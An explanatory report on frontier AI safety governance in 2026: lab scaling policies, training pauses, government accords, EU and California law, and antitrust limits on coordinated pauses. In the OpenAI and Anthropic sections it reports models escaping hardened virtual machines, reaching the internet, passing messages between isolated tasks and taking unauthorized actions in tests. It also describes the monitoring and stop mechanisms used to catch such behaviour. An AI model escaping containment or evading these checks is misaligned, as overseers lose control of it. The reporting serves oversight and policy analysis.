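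In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic openly weaken its commitments than quietly break them later, but he thinks it has replaced firm barriers with arguments that only Anthropic has to find reasonable. In April, the company clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't restore what the February revision removed.

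Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. It hopes this will push it to do work that conflicts with its immediate commercial priorities. One goal is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models.

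By April 2, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on whether changing how it keeps user data would improve its safeguards. Both goals were fairly easy to meet, since a company can do either without making any model safer. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which should be a better test.

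Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outside reviewers have to examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The company can therefore avoid a mandatory review by deciding that its models aren't yet highly capable, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own findings.

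Anthropic's February retreat from its pause promise drew criticism again just before its shares began trading. On November 18, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the retreat as evidence. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

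The statement is right about the February change, which Anthropic announced. It is less useful for comparing companies, because the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree on what Anthropic should do instead.

Amodei defended Anthropic's record in his essay of November 30. He reported new steps that Anthropic took without waiting for its rivals, though he didn't restore the old promise.

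### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

During its two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August, OpenAI secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Under the new rules, an automated monitor should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the run.

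A month later, OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The August improvements evidently hadn't been enough, but the second pause is also good evidence that OpenAI was willing to stop twice within two months while competing closely with Anthropic.

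During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring behavior that nobody predicted.

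Under an ordinary threshold, work continues unless a test finds a problem, whereas a safety case requires someone to explain first why the model won't escape, for instance, and to give evidence for each step of the explanation. This makes weak assumptions easier to find, but only if the reviewer can reject the case, so a manager with a launch date to meet is a poor choice of reviewer.

OpenAI then rebuilt its training environment so that models work offline. It had its strongest models attack the new environment, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described these results in October and explained how the company was resuming frontier training. Finding the flaws first was useful, but a test like this can't rule out flaws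 that only a stronger model would find, and OpenAI is building stronger models inside the same environment.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required reviews before a model moved from research to staff use and again before its release. A run now stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For other problems, the delay depends mostly on how long people take to order a stop. Under the August rules, an hour could pass between detection and that order, about 100 times as long as the stop itself.

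Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and in one case an outside company had set up the test environment incorrectly. By September 1, Anthropic had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

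The delay Amodei disclosed in November is different because he says no incident prompted it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

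Anthropic could lose less from a delay than the length of the delay suggests, because its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and the company can use the chips for customers or experiments. A later start with better methods might produce a model only three or four weeks late. Outsiders can't tell a delay for safety from one with another cause, such as late chips, though an embedded evaluator could.

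Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" before using the model in research to make future models more capable. The rule doesn't prohibit using the model for safety research during that time. Safety teams could therefore briefly have the strongest model to themselves, which is the kind of slowdown that helps them most.

But the wait is short, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as capability research. Amodei describes the wait as a first step towards a legal speed limit. Gould and Bostock expect it to cause only a small delay, so it is more useful as a trial of such a rule than as a way to gain time. Evaluators could find out in a few months whether staff kept to it and which projects caused arguments.

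Neither company's rules about competitors explain what it did in 2026. Most of the pauses followed accidents, and Anthropic's six-week delay went beyond what its policy clearly required. The frameworks are therefore a poor guide to how careful a company will be at a given time. They are more useful as a record of what the company has promised, so that employees and the public can object if it does less.

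### The accord, the Paris Call and the law

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. In August, the leading companies agreed to a framework that lets the government review frontier models, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish the framework. Without access to it, smaller developers can't easily prepare for its thresholds, and outsiders can't judge whether the review would catch a dangerous model.

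On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is public. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

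The accord has no detailed rules for how much risk is acceptable or how long a company should test. An auditor could therefore confirm that every control worked as the company intended and still have no basis for objecting to a reckless schedule. This structure would be sensible for a bank or an airline, where auditors can compare what they find with detailed rules. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it creates no new legal requirements, though the signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

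The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so a signer that slowed down would have no assurance that some of its strongest competitors would too.

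California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act impose legal duties. Like the accord and the Paris Call, they set neither a safety share nor a speed limit, but they give officials more power to check what companies do:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | None in law |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | None in law |
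| SB 53 | California officials, who receive reports and can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

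California's SB 53 holds companies to their own promises without setting a minimum, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their legal compliance documents from their voluntary policies. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules. A promise to pause that appears only in a voluntary policy is probably harder for California to enforce.

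The European rules go further, requiring companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control, and to report serious incidents. Most of the leading developers, though not Meta, have signed at least the safety chapter of a 2025 Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Signers promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Of all these arrangements, this promise comes closest to a duty to stop when rivals press ahead, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

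The fines also differ greatly. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, the company takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and 3% of a year's revenue in about 11 days. A company might still prefer to pay the larger fine if it expected to lose more by waiting, but the European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. That is probably a more serious threat than the fine for a company with many European customers.

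The US federal law that Amodei proposed in November would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, which these arrangements don't do. His proposal would let states go further than the federal law in most areas. Until something like this passes, companies that want a common pace have to agree on one themselves, which may be illegal.

### Why competition law gets in the way

In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit what companies produce. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to release fewer or weaker models for a year could look like an agreement of that kind.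 Customers would have less to choose from, and the companies could probably charge more.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule against engineers competing on price when bidding for work. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because competitors can't justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would be limiting a hazardous activity, not fixing prices, but relying on that argument would carry a large legal risk.

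Regulators have also punished companies for slowing technology down. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, whereas a pause in AI development is meant to make people safer. But an official who sees only that rivals have agreed to hold back a technology may struggle to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

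Even without an agreement, any company can slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining. Companies can generally share safety findings and develop technical standards, provided they don't use these to divide the market or shut out competitors. They can also jointly ask the government for a law that would slow all of them. Anthropic's promises about competitors are probably also safer legally than a joint pause, since it decides alone how to respond to what it sees its rivals do.

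The harder problem is verifying that a rival has slowed down. A company would want to see the rival's training schedule, compute use and planned releases. These are the details that competition authorities least want rivals to exchange, because companies could also use them to coordinate prices or products. An independent auditor could collect the information from each company and tell the others only whether it had kept to the agreed limit.

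A government could remove most of the legal risk in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but a customer or smaller rival could still sue and, if successful, recover three times its losses. Congress could pass the waiver that Amodei wants and Sacks opposes, perhaps for a fixed period and only for limits that an outside body verifies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly combines collective action by the companies with government measures that would "facilitate monitoring and coordination".

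A law that set the limit directly would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another. It would also answer part of Sacks's objection, because the government, not the companies, would choose the pace. But legislators would have to decide what to measure and how strict to be, and they would probably depend on the companies for much of the information they needed. An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, so slowing all frontier developers would still require an agreement between governments.
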